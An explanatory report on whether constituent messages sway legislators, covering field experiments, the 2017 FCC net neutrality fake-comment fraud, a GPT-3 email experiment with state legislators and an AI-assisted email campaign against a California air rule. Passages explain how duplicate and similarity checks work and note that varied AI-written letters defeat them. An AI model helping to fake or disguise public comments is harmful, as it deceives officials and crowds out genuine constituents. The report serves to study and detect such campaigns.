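In the first experiment, a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature briefed randomly chosen members about bills to help veterans. Though a volunteer, he was well connected, and he met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. The researchers counted how many signed up as cosponsors. The other three experiments concerned money for colleges and students. A private college's lobbyist, and later the president of a trade association of colleges, sent legislators research or economic forecasts, and the researchers counted how many tweeted their support. In the second and third experiments,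 the items were lines in the state budget, so there were no separate votes or cosponsors to count.

The table shows these results alongside those of the two experiments on constituents. The intervals for the first three lobbying experiments are calculated from the standard errors that Camp and colleagues report.

| Experiment | What legislators received | Outcome | Estimated change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
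| New Hampshire (Bergan) | About 3 emails from constituents | Votes | +20 |
| Michigan (Bergan) | 22, 33 or 65 calls from constituents | Vote | +11 to +12 |
| South, 2016 (Camp and colleagues) | A briefing from a citizen advocate | Cosponsorship | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
| North, 2016 (Camp and colleagues) | An emailed research report | Tweets | −1.4 (−4.1 to 1.3) |
| North, 2017 (Camp and colleagues) | The report by email and post | Tweets | −0.9 (−4.2 to 2.4) |
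| North, 2018 (Camp and colleagues) | An email from a trade association | Tweets | 0.0 (nobody tweeted) |

The intervals exclude any effect close to 12 points. The results do not necessarily contradict those from New Hampshire and Michigan, because the lobbyists offered expertise about a policy and said nothing about what voters in the district wanted. In the second and third experiments, the lobbyist emailed every legislator, including those in the control group, to ask for a tweet. Only the research report was randomly assigned, so these experiments tested whether a page of facts adds anything to a request. Tweeting about a budget line is also fairly unusual, whereas a legislator has to vote one way or the other, or be seen to abstain.

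Camp and colleagues argue that the messenger was the problem, because the same briefing worked when a legislative staff member gave it. Legislators briefed by the staff member supported 26.7% of the bills, compared with 16.3% in the control group, but the staff member had by chance been assigned more of the already popular bills. Adjusting for this reduces the gap to 4 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. An experiment a year earlier in the same legislature gives the argument stronger support, because the same staff member's briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 points.

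Another experiment, by Yan (2020), directly compared phone calls from constituents with calls from an interest group's employee. As Camp and colleagues summarise it, a call from the employee did not make state legislators any more likely to support the group's bill, while there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. This fits the idea that constituents have something to offer legislators that lobbyists lack. However, Grose and colleagues (2022) found that lobbying legislators' staff raised public support for a budget item by 12 points, though only when the lobbyist took the staff member out to dinner.

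Camp and colleagues also give a reason to be less confident in any large estimate, including Bergan's. People credit party leaders, donors, lobbyists, journalists and constituents with influence over the same votes. If each of them could reliably move legislators by 10 or 20 points, independently of the others, votes would vary far more than they do. Statisticians call this the piranha problem. The 20-point estimate from New Hampshire could be accurate for that bill in that year and still be much larger than the effect most campaigns should expect.

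### Getting supporters to write

The largest experiment on recruiting people to write to legislators took place in Britain in July 2019, when the People's Vote campaign was trying to win a second referendum on leaving the European Union. The House of Commons had rejected the idea twice that spring, by 27 votes and then by 12.

*Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, analysed an experiment in which the campaign emailed its supporters to ask them to write to their Member of Parliament (MP). The sample was 119,362 supporters whose MPs had not backed a second referendum. The campaign randomly sent four fifths of them one of four emails and sent the rest nothing. Of those who got an email, 3.4% used the campaign's online tool to write to their MP, compared with 0.1% of those who got none. The emails generated an estimated 3,344 extra messages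 to 346 MPs, an average of just under 10 each.

As far as the researchers could tell from traffic on WriteToThem, the most popular British website for contacting MPs, people would not otherwise have sent these messages by another route. Stressing that time was short made no difference. Telling supporters that their MP disagreed with them also made no difference on average, though it did prompt more of the campaign's previous donors to write.

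This study, which people sometimes cite as evidence that mass emails work, shows that they get people to write, but not whether the MPs changed their minds. The campaign randomised supporters rather than MPs, so each of the 346 MPs could have constituents in both groups, and there was no comparison group of similar MPs whom the campaign had left alone. Britain left the European Union without a second referendum, but that doesn't show the emails were useless, just as the Sierra Club's success doesn't show that its letters worked.

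### Prominent and partisan issues

Both of Bergan's experiments concerned state bills on which a legislator could plausibly be undecided, one on smoke-free workplaces and the other on school bullying. Few voters would have chosen a party because of either issue. Bergan warns that anti-bullying legislation got little media coverage and that the parties had no clear positions on it, and expects smaller effects on more publicised and polarised issues.

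There are no good experiments on votes in Congress, so the evidence for national issues comes from observational studies. In *Does the U.S. Congress Respond to Public Opinion on Trade?*, Lee, Pomirchy and Schonfeld tracked the positions members took on the North American Free Trade Agreement before the November 1993 vote. They found no sign that members changed position when opinion in their constituencies shifted, and suggest that interest groups may have mattered more.

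State legislators also follow their own views much of the time. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, used referendum results to measure each district's opinion of 33 laws in 10 states. Across 4,192 votes, legislators agreed with the majority in their district 66% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Legislators' ideology explained their votes better than their constituents' opinions did, and Matsusaka found no reliable evidence that competitive elections or media attention made legislators more likely to vote with their district's majority.

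Neither study measured a letter campaign, which might change votes even where a shift in public opinion that nobody reported to the legislator did not. But the studies suggest that most votes on a prominent issue are settled before the letters arrive. Messages also face more competition for attention in Congress. A typical congressional office received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, so 22 calls would be about 2% of one week's messages.

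The Michigan result is therefore somewhat encouraging for organisers working on a state AI liability bill that has no party line and little press coverage. A campaign to change votes in Congress on abortion would probably have a much smaller effect, though no experiment has measured how much smaller.

### Identical text and hidden organisers

None of these experiments compared form letters with personal ones. The emails in New Hampshire may mostly have been form letters, but *Writing Your Representatives* notes that the 2009 paper didn't specify. The Michigan callers all made the same request, presumably in their own words. None of the experiments varied whether legislators were told who had organised the messages. The 2016 staff experiment did vary the wording, but it measured what staff said they would do, not how legislators voted. A later field experiment with AI-written letters measured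 whether legislators replied.

Nobody seems to have tested whether personal wording or hiding the organiser helps to win legislators' votes. Such a test would be difficult because there are so few legislators. Suppose that personal calls win over 76% of legislators and scripted calls 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need roughly 900 legislators in each group, or 1,800 in total, which is about 12 times as many as Michigan has. They would all need to be voting on comparable bills, and organisers in a dozen states would have to agree to use the version they thought was worse for half of the legislators.

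Organised contact sometimes changes votes. In Michigan the organiser handled much of the process, from choosing the constituents to connecting their calls, and support still rose. Legislators either didn't notice the coordination or didn't dismiss the calls entirely because of it. The result doesn't show whether naming the Alliance at the start of each call would have lost votes, won votes or made no difference.

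### What a changed vote costs

*Writing Your Representatives* uses the two Bergan experiments to estimate how many messages it takes to change the outcome of a legislative vote. It reduces the experiments' effects to be cautious, then calculates the change in support per message. It multiplies this by the number of legislators and by the chance that a one-point shift in support would change the outcome, which it estimates from congressional records. The result is about 17,000 messages per changed outcome for a campaign in a state like Michigan, with a 90% range from 6,200 to 130,000.

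For Congress, the post scales the state figure up by population, then doubles it because members of Congress probably get more messages per resident and more lobbying of other kinds. This gives an estimate of 2.2 million messages, with a range of 810,000 to 17 million. Including the time people spend writing, the cost is about $26 a message, or $440,000 for the state and $58 million for Congress. The post concludes that messaging campaigns are very cost-effective, and that a federal version of the AI safety laws that California and New York have passed would probably be worth $58 million.

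The post gives a wide range for the cost of changing an outcome in Congress, from $4 million to $500 million. The choice of average also matters. The $58 million figure is a median, and the corresponding mean is only $17 million because it gives a lot of weight to the possibility that messages are far more effective than they seem. According to the post, the figure is meant for campaigns of normal size, such as 19,000 messages for a 1% chance of changing an outcome in Congress, and nobody can buy a law by sending 2.2 million messages.

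A bigger difficulty is that the experiments did not measure an effect per message. If 22 calls to each of Michigan's 148 legislators win 18 votes, that is about 180 calls per vote, but if it takes 65 calls to each, it is about 540. Both figures are consistent with the finding that extra calls added nothing, yet they differ by a factor of three, and applying them to Congress would add more uncertainty. The first few messages to each legislator might also have much more effect than the average, and the rest almost none.

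The estimate also rests on two bills, both studied by the same researcher, and the experiments included only supporters' messages. Opponents can also write to legislators about a contested bill. The value of people's time is only part of the expense, because a campaign also has to recruit them. At the 3.4% response rate that People's Vote achieved, getting 19,000 messages would take a list of about 560,000 people who already cared enough about the cause to sign up.

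Most of these objections matter less for an individual who already cares about a bill. An email takes a few minutes, and the experiments suggest that a small number of emails can make a difference in a state legislature, so the post's advice to send one is reasonable. The post's estimate gives much weaker support for a group spending millions of dollars on letters to Congress.

The estimate also can't settle which kind of letter to ask for. It assumes that people write their own letters, but the post estimates that a form letter takes about a tenth of the time, which would cut the cost from $26 to $2.60. Form letters would then be more cost-effective if each had more than a tenth of the effect of a personal letter. *Talking to Congress* warns that form emails "might be net negative", but more than half of the staff in each of the Congressional Management Foundation's surveys thought that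 such emails had at least some influence.

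## How coordination is detected: the net neutrality comments and a test with AI-written letters

It is hard to say how often recipients notice hidden coordination, because nobody can count the campaigns that fooled everyone. The best-documented failure to hide coordination is from 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, asked for public comments on net neutrality. Journalists suspected fraud almost at once, but investigators took four years to establish most of what had happened.

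### Twenty-two million comments

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some sites or charging others for faster delivery. The FCC adopted rules to enforce it in 2015, under President Obama. Two years later the FCC's new chairman, Ajit Pai, proposed repealing them. US agencies must normally invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them, but they don't have to side with the majority.

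The non-partisan Pew Research Center downloaded every comment that the FCC received online between 27 April and 30 August. Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor (2017), in *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality*, counted 21.7 million, up from nearly 4 million the last time the FCC asked about the subject. Only 6% were unique. Seven texts, six of them against net neutrality, made up 38% of the total.

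Those figures are evidence of coordination, but not of fraud. The most common text on Pew's list, with 2.8 million copies, came from Battle for the Net, a website where supporters of net neutrality could sign a prewritten statement. Three of the popular texts opposing net neutrality came from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's website.

The office of New York's Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that a campaign funded by Broadband for America, an industry group whose members included AT&T and Comcast, produced more than 8.5 million of them. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million in favour of net neutrality. The office could not trace about 1.6 million more, also in favour. Slightly more than half of the fake comments therefore supported keeping the rules, although people usually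 remember the affair as an industry scandal.

Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on its comments. According to internal documents, it wanted to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The campaign hired six lead generators, firms that collect consumers' contact details and sell them. They were supposed to attract supporters with prizes such as gift cards, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Law & Crime lists other offers, from discounted children's films to free trials of "male enhancement products". An invitation to oppose net neutrality would appear alongside the offer.

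Nearly all the firms skipped this step and invented the responses. One copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from stolen records that a hacker had put online, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*. The same industry campaign also produced half a million fake letters to Congress.

The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm knew about the fraud, and so did not find that they had broken New York law. But they had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's involvement. In the case of the stolen records, Broadband for America had hired a consultancy, which hired a second company, which hired the firm that copied the names, and a sponsor that far from the senders can't honestly guarantee that they exist.

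### Comparing the texts

The easiest check is for exact duplicates. In a 2017 HackerNoon analysis, data scientist Jeff Kao ran each comment through a hash function, which turns a text into a short code. Identical texts get identical codes, so a computer can count them quickly. Removing the duplicates reduced more than 22 million comments to 2,955,182 different texts.

Changing a single comma is enough to defeat that check, so analysts also measure how similar two texts are. One simple measure divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in both together. Take these two sentences:

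- Please vote against this harmful bill.
- Please vote against this dangerous bill.

They share 5 of 7 distinct words, a score of 0.71, and software would easily pair them. If the organiser rewrites the first sentence as "I hope this bill gets rejected", the two versions share only "this" and "bill" out of 10 distinct words, and the score drops to 0.20. But a nurse who had never heard of the campaign might write "This bill would close my clinic", which would also score 0.20 against the original first sentence. Counting shared words therefore can't distinguish the organiser's paraphrase from the nurse's own objection.

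Pew used a different similarity measure, also running from 0 to 1, and treated two comments as the same if they scored at least 0.95. Two comments with the same sentences in a different order scored 0.98, so they matched, but a two-sentence comment and a copy missing its second sentence scored below the threshold. A threshold this strict will seldom group independent letters together, but it misses coordinated letters that have been disguised.

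Some organisers had disguised their comments. Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2017) reproduces a template for a sentence in which the writer could "urge", "advocate" or "encourage" the FCC to "overturn" or "rescind" the rules, and so on through six sets of alternatives. It can produce

3 × 2 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 1,440

versions of one sentence. Two such sentences in a row would give more than 2 million different comments. Both sides used templates like this.

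Kao found them by comparing the comments' meanings. His software represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words of similar meaning, and averaged them over the whole comment. Swapping "overturn" for "rescind" hardly changes the average, so comments from the same template have similar averages. Kao found 1.3 million comments against net neutrality that came from a single template, almost all of them worded differently. After he removed all the groups and duplicates, fewer than 800,000 comments remained, or 3% to 4% of the total.

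Pew's 6% comes to about 1.3 million comments, so many of those it counted as unique were probably variations on a template. Next TV's *FFTF, Pew Spar Over FCC Net Neutrality Docket Analysis* reports that, according to an FCC spokesperson, a single sentence supporting net neutrality accounted for 7,568,949 comments, which came from only 50,508 names and street addresses. That sentence should top Pew's list by a wide margin, but it isn't on the list, and this mismatch is harder to explain. If the FCC's count is right, one text made up about a third of all the comments and Pew's 38% for the top seven is much too low.

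Even a perfect measure of similarity would show only that texts have a common source. As the Technology Policy Institute notes, a fill-in-the-blanks letter isn't fraudulent if a real person chose the words and signed it. Investigators had to use evidence other than the text to find out whether a real person had done so.

### Times, addresses and phone calls

Pew took the timing of the comments as a sign of automation. On nine occasions the FCC received more than 75,000 comments in the same second, including 475,482 at 2:57:15 p.m. on 19 July.

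Fight for the Future, the campaign group that ran Battle for the Net, said in *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017) that it had collected the comments in the largest burst on its site and uploaded them in one file, as the FCC encouraged groups to do. Pew's Lee Rainie replied that Pew's report had not called bulk filing wrong or judged which comments were legitimate. A burst like this proves that somebody delivered the comments together, but people may have signed them over several weeks.

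The times when people supposedly signed are more revealing. In 2017 Texas legislators received more than 17,000 letters asking them to subsidise home schooling and private school fees. BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* examined the data behind the letters, which came from LCX Digital, an advertising firm that also worked on the net neutrality campaign. Texans had apparently been as likely to sign at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m. All 11 signers from the town of Keene had used internet connections belonging to a Major League Baseball company in New York.

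Email addresses gave more clues. In the net neutrality proceeding, 57% of comments came with either a temporary address or one that also appeared on another comment. The FCC was supposed to verify addresses, but Pew could confirm that it had done so for only 3% of comments. A temporary address doesn't prove that the sender is fake, since the FCC published commenters' details and some people may have wanted privacy. But ten disposable email domains each supplied around 900,000 comments, which is more suspicious because people choosing for themselves would hardly have divided so evenly. The Technology Policy Institute mapped the street addresses on those comments and found no geographic pattern that identified the fakes.

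BuzzFeed News also compared commenters' details with known data breaches. A consultancy called Media Bridge had uploaded 1.9 million comments against net neutrality, and 94% of the email addresses appeared in a single breach. Media Bridge denied any fraud and argued that a high match rate was a sign of validity, because most Americans are in some breached database. That argument is reasonable for breaches in general, but no other large uploader had more than a 50% overlap with this one. The comments also included one from Luke Skywalker of Marietta, Georgia, with an address that exactly matched the one in the stolen file.

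Nearly all the remaining names had come from an earlier campaign about cable television boxes. About 100,000 people had apparently commented in that campaign in 2016, and 99.9% of their names and addresses appeared again a year later on net neutrality comments. By comparison, when the People's Vote campaign in Britain emailed its own supporters, 3.4% of them wrote to their MP.

The last check, which anyone can make, is to phone the supposed senders. In February 2018 Gary Simrill, the majority leader of South Carolina's House, received a form email about the sale of an energy company from a close friend. Simrill thought this odd, noticed that the reply address was unfamiliar, and called the friend, who had not sent it. In Texas, Representative Drew Springer got a letter in his predecessor's name. He then phoned dozens of other supposed senders, and none remembered sending a letter.

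Congressional staff have probably read too much into denials like these, because some genuine senders forget. But forgetting is very unlikely to explain a long run of denials. Even if half of all genuine senders forgot, the chance that ten in a row would deny writing is 1 in 1,024. Ten calls can therefore expose a campaign that faked all its senders. They are much less useful if the campaign faked only a tenth of them, since one person in ten could easily have forgotten. A California air regulator later checked its own commenters in a similar way.

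### What difference the fakes made

Which side had more support depends on which comments are excluded. The Technology Policy Institute classified a random sample of 220,000 comments and found that 61% opposed the repeal. When it removed those with disposable email addresses, about two thirds of the rest favoured repeal. Kao removed every duplicate and every comment that belonged to a group, read 1,000 of those left, and found only three that clearly favoured repeal.

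Kao disclosed having once clerked for an FCC commissioner who championed net neutrality, but had published the data for others to check. The Institute found that the unique comments in its sample generally favoured repeal, the opposite of Kao's result. The template probably explains the difference, because any count that treated its 1.3 million disguised comments as unique would find that they outnumbered 800,000 real ones.

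Kao's figure is still a poor guide to public opinion. People who write their own comment tend to be the most committed, and Kao's method discards everyone who sincerely signed a form letter. The fake comments made it harder to know how many sincere signers each side had.

The FCC repealed the net neutrality rules on 14 December 2017 by 3 votes to 2, along party lines. Its spokesperson had said that a rulemaking "is not a public opinion poll" and that the agency cared about the quality of comments, not the quantity. The 2015 vote to adopt the rules had also been 3 to 2 along party lines, even though opponents had submitted nearly 800,000 comments through a single group and claimed that the comments were overwhelmingly on their side. The comments probably decided neither vote. If they helped the industry in 2017, they did so by making it harder to say that the public opposed the repeal.

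The coordination was also traced too late to affect the vote. Soon after the comment period opened, reporters found people who denied having commented. But investigators needed subpoenas to follow the chain of contractors, and the Attorney General didn't publish the findings until May 2021, more than three years after the vote.

By then the firms had something to lose. The table combines the settlements of 2021 with a second set that Insurance Journal (2023) reports.

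| Firm | Fake net neutrality comments | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | About 4.8 million | $3.7 million |
| Opt-Intelligence | More than 250,000 | $550,000 |
| React2Media | About 329,000 | $150,000 |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 |
| Ifficient | More than 840,000, supplied by other firms | $85,000 |

The settlements total about $5 million, or 59 cents for each of the industry campaign's 8.5 million comments. Broadband for America had spent about 49 cents on each. The settlements also covered more than 1 million fake comments on other proposed rules and more than 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions, which lead generators from the net neutrality campaign had produced. Lead ID paid only 2 cents per net neutrality comment in its settlement, which is unlikely to deter anyone.

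### Emails written by GPT-3

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether AI-written letters could get past the people who read legislators' mail. They describe the experiment in *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, published by Brookings. Undergraduates wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, on these letters and had it write new ones. They sent 32,398 emails to roughly 7,200 state legislators, some written by the students and some by GPT-3, and compared how many of each got replies.

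Legislators answered the AI-written emails slightly less often than the human-written ones, by 2 percentage points. The reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. On education, the rate was slightly higher for the AI-written emails, though that could be chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, it was about 4 points lower.

The overall gap is small but probably real. If the emails were evenly split and can be treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference is at most

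1.96 × √(0.25 / 16,199 + 0.25 / 16,199) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 points.

For a single issue, with about 5,400 emails, it could be as much as 2.7 points. The gaps on guns and health care could therefore be as big as the overall one, even though each issue looks like a tie.

A few legislators later told the researchers what had made them suspicious. One email began "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter." In another, the writer claimed to be a rifle owner and hunter, then took inconsistent positions on guns. Other emails were bland or repetitive, or got facts wrong. Kreps and Kriner also advise staff to be wary of letters that mention nothing specific to the district, although that would also cast doubt on many genuine form letters.

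GPT-3 is now outdated, and current models rarely make mistakes like these, so someone who repeated the experiment today might find no gap. But staff have had several years to grow suspicious of fluent emails from strangers, and they might answer fewer of both kinds.

### What a reply proves

Kreps and Kriner treat a reply as a sign that the office found the email credible, reasoning that a busy legislator would not answer something obviously robotic. That makes sense for gibberish, but a reply to anything better is weak evidence of what the office believed, because offices often send a stock letter without deciding whether the constituent is real. Most House offices in the Congressional Management Foundation's first survey answered form emails that agreed with the member, even though many staff suspected that such emails were sent without the senders' consent.

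Some of the replies are better evidence, because a legislator who writes back with personal feeling presumably believes a person wrote the email. According to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*, legislators responded personally to some of the AI's emails, including one in the voice of a 15-year-old girl with a pregnant friend. But the experiment did not measure whether anyone changed a vote or even mentioned the email to a colleague.

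The experiment also doesn't show whether legislators would have treated letters from real constituents differently. They answered the students' letters and GPT-3's at similar rates, but the students had written on request, for both sides of each issue, so neither set came from constituents expressing their own views.

### AI text is not the same as coordination

Kreps told Gothamist that repetition gave the FCC comments away, and that AI removes this clue because every output is different. She is right about detecting coordination, but repetition did not prove the fraud, since Battle for the Net's comments were just as repetitive. Investigators proved it with stolen address lists, company records and people who said they had never commented, and better-written comments would not have hidden any of that evidence.

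Software that detects AI writing could replace text matching, but it would wrongly flag many letters written by people. In 2023 Kreps and Kriner put the accuracy of such software at close to 90%, a figure too old to be a good guide to current models. Even at that accuracy, if an office receives 1,000 letters, 100 of them written by AI, and the software is right 90% of the time about both kinds, it will flag 90 of the AI letters and 90 of the 900 human ones. Half of the flagged letters will have been written by people.

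People who send AI-written letters may have done nothing wrong. A man whose English is poor might, on his own, ask a chatbot to explain to his representative why a bus route matters to him, and mean every word. A trade association could get 500 members to copy out its letter by hand, and a perfect AI detector would not flag any of them. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*, advice to federal agencies from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), distinguishes three kinds of comment. Mass comments arrive in large volumes, often through an organised campaign. Computer-generated comments have their substance written by software. Falsely attributed comments carry the names of people who did not submit them. The third kind is the fraud, and it does not require AI, as the FCC found when it received the same sentence 7.5 million times.

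Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana reintroduced the Comment Integrity and Management Act in July 2026, after the House passed an earlier version in 2024. His office says the bill would require agencies to verify that humans submit the comments. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026) adds that the bill should not discourage mass comments, calling them "a vital part of the regulatory process". This check might have stopped the student's script, but it would not by itself establish that the human is the person named on the comment, or that nobody had organised the campaign.

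Fake messages can also make officials suspicious of real ones. After the fake emails in South Carolina, Simrill told BuzzFeed News that they had "poisoned the well", because it was now unclear whether each new message was "fake advocacy or someone who really needs something". *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) begins to study such indirect effects, including what happens when people know that AI may have drafted a message. If offices start to discount every well-written letter, the man with the bus route will be hurt whether or not he used a chatbot.

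An organiser can now defeat most text comparisons by giving each supporter a different AI-written letter. If the supporters are real and have agreed to their letters, their addresses will be valid too, and they will confirm sending the letters if the office calls. To detect the coordination, the office would have to ask whether a group had suggested writing, and many senders would probably say yes.

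## The AI-assisted campaign against a California clean-air rule

In June 2025 Southern California's air regulator rejected two rules on gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 emails against them. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for advocacy, and several people named as senders later denied writing them. Nobody has shown how many of the emails were fake, whether AI wrote any of them, or whether the rules would have passed without them. The case has still become a standard example of AI faking public opinion and changing a government decision, and it may deserve that reputation.

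### Two rounds of emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on the rules, which aimed to cut smog-forming gases from furnaces and water heaters. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation that traced the emails in February 2026, describes fees starting at $100 for a new gas furnace and $50 for a gas water heater. The rules also set sales targets for electric heaters of 30% in 2027 and 90% by 2036. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

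People could still have bought gas heaters, though manufacturers would probably have passed the fees on to them. But opponents, including the Southern California Gas Company, called the rules a "ban", according to Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026).

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick to find people who would object. He and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described the work in a sponsored interview, Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Klink said he needed "real emails from real voters" quickly. CiviClick contacted more than half a million people from its database. Partway through, the district amended the rules, and its staff pointed out that the emails were about the old version. Klink ordered a second round, which he said produced three times as many emails as the first.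 If the two rounds totaled about 20,000 emails, the first produced roughly 5,000 and the second roughly 15,000.

Those numbers are not suspicious in themselves. Twenty thousand emails from half a million people is a 4% response rate, only slightly higher than People's Vote got in Britain. But People's Vote was writing to its own supporters, while CiviClick had to interest its contacts in a technical rule about furnaces.

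On 6 June the board voted 7–5 against the rules and sent them back to a committee. Klink's role became public two months later because he and CiviClick wanted to advertise it. It is still unclear who paid for the campaign. Clevinger said that Klink had raised the money, and Klink did not answer when the Los Angeles Times asked where it came from. Klink is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the gas company's parent. But the firm has more than 100 clients, and Klink also runs his own business, so the connection is a reason to ask Sempra about the money but does not prove that Sempra paid.

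### Five replies out of 172

The district normally gets only a handful of comments on an agenda item, so its staff wondered about the emails from the start. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that others came from a single CiviClick address but bore different people's names. Advocacy software often sends messages on people's behalf, so a shared address doesn't show that the senders were fake. The district could have worked out from the address which software had sent the emails, but not who was paying for it.

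Staff contacted 172 of the named senders to ask whether they had written or authorised a message. Of the five who replied, two said they had and three said they knew nothing about it.

Three in five sounds like a lot, but five replies can't establish much. If *p* is the share of named senders who would deny writing, the chance that at least three out of five random senders deny it is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

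The chance of three or more denials falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 15%, and the chance of three or fewer falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 95%. The 95% confidence interval for *p* is therefore about 15% to 95%, or about 3,000 to 19,000 of the 20,000 emails.

That wide range assumes that the people who replied were typical, which may not be true. People who learn that a stranger has used their name have a strong reason to reply, while people who did send the email may see no need to confirm it. Even if only 17 of the 172 (about 10%) had never written, replies from 3 of them and 2 of the other 155 would have given the district the same result. The bias could also run the other way, because people whose names came from an old list may no longer use those addresses, and some people will have taken the district's message for a scam. In principle, the share of the 172 who never wrote could be anything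 from 2% to 99%.

The district told Takemura that it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch. A hundred replies from a random sample would have given it a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, but at the same response rate, getting that many would have meant contacting around 3,400 people. Phoning them might have worked better.

Other evidence also suggests that some people did not consent. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article, reports that a Sierra Club campaigner reached four more of the named senders, and all four denied writing. Adding them to the district's five makes 7 denials in 9 and would narrow the interval to roughly 40% to 97%, but the Sierra Club had supported the rules, and nothing indicates that the campaigner chose names at random. In North Carolina, where CiviClick generated emails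 supporting a gas pipeline, two county commissioners replied to messages they thought constituents had sent. Takemura, citing E&E News, reports that the constituents had not sent them.

Together, these denials make it likely that some South Coast emails were sent without the named sender's agreement. A few of the people who denied sending one may have forgotten, as also happens with people who write to congressional offices. The denials are far from enough to show that most of the 20,000 emails were fake, and the two confirmations show that at least some were real.

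Politicians and lobby groups soon overstated the evidence. Three people had told the district they were unaware of the messages, but associations representing California's cities and counties wrote that "many" had, in a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026).

### CiviClick's denial

CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. In the Fast Company article, it says it uses AI to help real people personalise what they send. For example, the software asks a supporter how a tax increase would affect her budget, then turns her answers into an email. It also predicts who is likely to respond to a campaign.

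Clevinger goes further about South Coast, saying that CiviClick did not use its AI tools there at all, according to Takemura. The Los Angeles Times had reported that the platform was "powered by" AI and that it was unclear what part AI had played. Government Technology's headline made the much stronger claim that the comments were AI-generated.

Clevinger's denial is hard to reconcile with the sponsored interview, in which he boasted of "personalized 1-to-1 messages" and of storytelling at a "uniquely granular level". Futurism found that the company also advertised an AI message generator with "auto-randomizing" text and unlimited subject lines. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Takemura that he was highly skeptical of the denial. Still, Clevinger may have exaggerated to promote his product, and an organiser can vary thousands of letters without AI, as both sides of the net neutrality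 fight did in 2017 with lists of interchangeable phrases. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reported in June 2026 that the district had examined the emails' language and metadata and found them suspect, but had not concluded that AI wrote them.

Whether the senders agreed to the emails matters more than whether AI wrote them. Even those who agreed may have done so because they thought the district wanted to ban gas heaters. Klink himself got the rules wrong in the interview, saying that one of them covered air conditioners.

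### Whether the emails changed the vote

Insiders at the district told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, though the district's spokeswoman would not comment on whether they had. Evan George, who wrote the Legal Planet post, watched the meeting and recalled that many members mentioned concerned citizens when explaining their votes. Carlos Rodriguez, the mayor pro tem of Yorba Linda, voted no and said some of his constituents were "ready to run him out of town".

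But Rodriguez may have been thinking of objections other than the emails. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many opponents talked about the cost of new appliances and the strain on the power grid. Klink told the Los Angeles Times that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. The gas company and its allies had been urging mayors to testify and pass resolutions. A board member who is also a city politician may well give more weight to objections from other cities than to emails from strangers.

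Board members also had legal reasons to hesitate. In the weeks before the vote, Bill Essayli, the US Attorney in Los Angeles, warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. In 2023, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. Even without the emails, a member could have voted no to avoid a lawsuit.

Clevinger said the campaign "won by one vote", but reversing the result would have taken more than one switched vote. If one of the seven had switched sides, the vote would have been 6–6, and a tied proposal normally fails. The rules would have passed if two of the seven had switched, or if one had switched and the thirteenth member, whose vote is missing from the total, had also voted for them.

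An effect as large as the 11 to 12 percentage points in Daniel Bergan's Michigan experiment would have moved about 1.4 of the 12 votes. On average, that is slightly too few to change the outcome, but chance could easily have made up the difference. The comparison is loose because the Michigan callers were all real and few people were fighting over their bill, whereas the South Coast members heard from organised groups on both sides.

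Klink and the rules' supporters agree on little else, but both say the emails were powerful, and both have a reason to say so. Klink sells campaigns, and he told his industry's magazine that CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference". When a newspaper began asking questions, he called the emails an important part of a larger effort. Environmental groups would rather have lost to fake emails than to voters worried about their bills. The emails probably made it easier to vote no, but it is unclear whether two members would otherwise have voted yes.

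### Calls for an investigation

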